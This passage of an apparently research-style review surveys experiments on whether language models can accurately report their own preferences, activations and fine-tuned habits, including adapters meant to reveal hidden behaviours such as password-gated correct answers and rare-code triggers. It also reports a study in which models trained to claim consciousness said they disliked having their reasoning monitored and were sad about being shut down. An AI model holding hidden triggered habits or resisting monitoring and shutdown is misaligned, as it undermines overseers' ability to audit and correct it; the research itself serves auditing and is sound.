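|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters with trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| New characters | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The researchers drew each character's weights independently, so fifty examples about Macbeth and others contain no information about Thor's taste in refrigerators. The second round must therefore have helped the models use something they had already learned. We can't tell from this whether that was the state that drives Thor's choices or a separate description of it.

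The result for new characters is more encouraging about reports of a model's ordinary values, since no one had implanted these preferences. It is also harder to interpret, because common sense may shape both the choices and the reports. Asking an outside model to guess the weights would show how much of the 0.71 common sense explains. Both tests used questions in the same form as the training examples, and Plunkett and colleagues tested only reports about how a model weighs attributes.

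### Describing the network's own activations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to describe directions in the original model's activations. The researchers fed each direction into the copy as if it were a token in the prompt, and trained the copy to describe the kind of text that direction responds to. For example, a direction that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" should get the description "city names". They also trained other models on the same task for comparison.

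The table gives scores out of 100. For new directions, a language model scored how closely each description matched a reference description. For whole activations, which were not part of the training, the score is 100 times the correlation between the activity predicted from the description and the real activity.

| Model giving the description | New directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
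| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with better conversion | 74 | 34 |
| Description of the most similar training direction | 59 | 39 |

The copy did much better than the larger Llama, so capability alone doesn't explain its success. But Llama-3-8B, a different model from the same family, did just as well as the copy. The larger Llama uses longer vectors, so the researchers had to convert the target's vectors before feeding them in. The larger Llama's scores rose sharply when they fitted this conversion beforehand to match the two models' activations. Much of the copy's advantage therefore seems to come from representing information in a similar way to the target. Song and colleagues likewise argue that similarity between models can look like self-knowledge.

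The researchers found the same kind of advantage when they trained models to predict how an output would change if someone replaced an internal activation or deleted part of the prompt. In all three tasks, they trained only the explainer and left the target model unchanged. The trained copy therefore describes the model as it was before training, and the researchers acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. The copy is still useful, and one could in principle give it a preference vector like the one Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma and ask what the vector responds to.

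### Adapters that report a hidden habit

An auditor may want a fine-tuned model to describe what its fine-tuning taught it. *Introspection Adapters* made many versions of one model, each with a known habit, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers then trained a single additional adapter to make the versions state their habits, and tested it on others they had held out. When two versions get the same question, they differ only in their weights, so describing each one's habit correctly has to depend on something the habit's training left behind.

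In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that this adapter worked inconsistently. They tested it on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden habit and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one answer described the target behaviour. The adapter scored 1.00 for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies and 0.00 for one that switches entirely to French. For the second model, nearly every answer confidently described some other habit. When they used a larger adapter on fewer layers to teach the phrase-inserting habit, the self-report score fell from 1.00 to 0.10.

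Their alternative is to train a separate reporting adapter for each model. They first compute a direction for what the model learned,

*v* = average of *h*(training prompts) − average of *h*(neutral prompts),

where *h* is the activation vector just before the model replies. They then train the adapter on open-ended self-descriptions that mention no particular habit. During this training, they add a penalty of max(0, 0.2 − cos(*h*, *v*)), which disappears once the cosine similarity between the activations and *v* reaches 0.2. This keeps the learned habit active while the model talks about itself. A further penalty keeps the model describing the habit in ordinary English, because otherwise it may simply start answering in French.

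The new adapters had an average hit rate of 0.66, up from 0.39 for the older one, and described a wrong habit in 29% of all answers, down from 59%. They also detected some effects that went beyond the training examples. One model was trained only on false answers to trivia questions, and a language model judged that 420 of 500 reports about it described a general tendency to say false things. Independent raters upheld only about 30% of such judgments across the tests, so the real number is probably much lower.

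Even when a model correctly reported a habit, it often made up the conditions that trigger it. For example, a model might say that it switches to French when the user greets it in Spanish, although the real trigger is a rare code. The conditions also matter when a model describes its values, because "I give dangerous advice" is a poor description of a model that does so only when the conversation turns to fish.

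Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested whether the reports merely repeat the training data. They trained a reporting adapter for each of five checkpoints of the French-switching model. The hit rate was at most 0.08 at the two checkpoints where the model had barely learned the habit, and above 0.50 at the three where it had largely learned it. All the adapters used the same training data, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

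This shows that *v* contains information about the habit once the model has learned it. But the adapter probably learns to push the activations towards *v* by itself. If someone later removed the habit but left the adapter in place, the adapter might still make the model report the habit. The report would then reflect the researchers' earlier measurement and no longer depend on what the model does.

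### Training on a model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach models about tendencies of their own that no one had implanted. They measured how four models answered yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, then fine-tuned each model on its own results. In each training example, the model saw several questions and had to estimate how many out of 100 like them it would answer with "Yes". The correct answer was the measured rate.

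Each model's score measures its tendency to say "yes" whatever the question. If a model claims a trait in 80% of the questions where claiming it requires "yes", but in only 60% of those where it requires "no", the gap is 20 points. This gap differs a good deal between models, so general knowledge about AI assistants is little help in predicting it. The table shows correlations across 40 held-out categories.

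| Model | Prediction before training | After, compared with new behaviour | After, compared with old behaviour | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed how they answered the questions. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The training data describe the model before training, so researchers would have to keep measuring and retraining the model until the description matched its behaviour.

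Qwen shows the problem most clearly, since its predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed most, but its predictions fit the new behaviour considerably better than the old, even though every training answer came from the old behaviour. Its predictions may have followed the change in its behaviour, or training it to state certain rates may have moved its behaviour towards those rates. Blandfort and Pawar nevertheless say that Llama, too, partly describes its old behaviour.

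The improvement hardly carried over to other kinds of behaviour. The correlation between Gemma's self-reports about discriminating between applicants and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the training had also made Gemma more typical, which raised the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of other models by 0.12. Only the remaining 0.29 can count as knowledge specific to Gemma. Across the four models, self-reports about exam accuracy and about giving in to mistaken users did not consistently improve.

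Training models to predict their own individual answers didn't help either. Following the method of Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on 30,000 questions about its own next response, such as what its second word would be. Its accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on the other evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

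These results fit with those of Plunkett and colleagues, whose models improved on new characters but always answered the same kind of question. Skill at one kind of self-report seems to transfer much more easily to similar questions than to different ones. Perez and Long's approach depends on the harder transfer, from questions about measurable properties to questions about desires.

### Descriptions that change the model

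Training a model on a false description of itself might make the description true, if such training can shift behaviour. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, summarise an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on text in which the model claims to be conscious. The models then expressed preferences that did not appear in the training text. They said they disliked having their reasoning monitored, were sad about being shut down, wanted lasting memory and autonomy, and deserved moral consideration. The shift was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

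According to the persona account, this happens because in the text models learn from, a machine that says it is conscious usually also wants to stay switched on, so training a model to make that claim also teaches it the character's other traits. But the evidence for most of these new preferences is what the models said, and the models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. The experiment shows that changing one self-description can change others, but it is weaker evidence that the models' choices changed to match.

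Ishikawa and colleagues looked for effects on other tasks. They trained five small models on 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?", rewarding answers that strongly expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness. Each model's original version judged the answers. They also trained copies with the reward reversed. Compared with these copies, the models trained to express feelings were less easily swayed by a user's opinion and less biased on questions where the context settles the answer, but they answered factual questions less truthfully.

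The changes therefore went beyond how the models talked about themselves. Because the comparison is with the reversed copies, some of the difference may come from training those copies to sound more like machines. The tests also didn't cover any of the desires the models had learned to express, such as the desire to continue existing. To show that a description had produced the matching disposition, researchers would need to train a model to call itself cautious and then offer it gambles in a new conversation. If it became more cautious, its statement would have made itself true, as an avowal does, though the model would not have deliberated.

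### Testing whether the report depends on the value

Training rewards an answer for matching a label, however the model produced it. Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded strong expressions of feeling and deliberately made no claim about whether they were true. Plunkett and colleagues rewarded true reports, but a model could have produced these by repeating a stored description.

A model can also give a grounded answer without any training on self-reports. In one experiment in *Me, Myself, and π*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to each prompt with a randomly assigned word. The model also learned to name the assigned word when asked what its first word would be, although the training never included that question. This is probably because the prompt calls up the word in both cases. If so, removing that association would change both the response and the prediction.

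After training a model on reports, researchers could check for correct confabulators to find out whether its reports are grounded. They would freeze the part of the model that this training changed, then edit only the weights that Gregor's choices depend on until he prefers cheap washing machines. Attribution patching could help them find those weights. If the model's report is grounded, the number for price should change sign while the other four stay roughly the same. If the report comes from a stored description, all five should stay the same.

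Retraining Gregor on new choices would be easier than editing the weights, but it could store a new description along with the new preference, so causal bypassing would still be possible. The researchers should also make an edit of similar size that doesn't change his choices. If that changes the report too, the first edit may have changed it only by disrupting the model's ability to answer.

The same test could be used where nobody knows the right answer, as long as researchers have a candidate for the state being reported. Perez and Long, for example, suggest checking whether a model's predictions of future reward help cause its reports of pain. Researchers could alter those predictions and see whether the reports change. If they did, that would show that the reports depend on the predictions, but whether the predictions amount to pain would remain a philosophical question.
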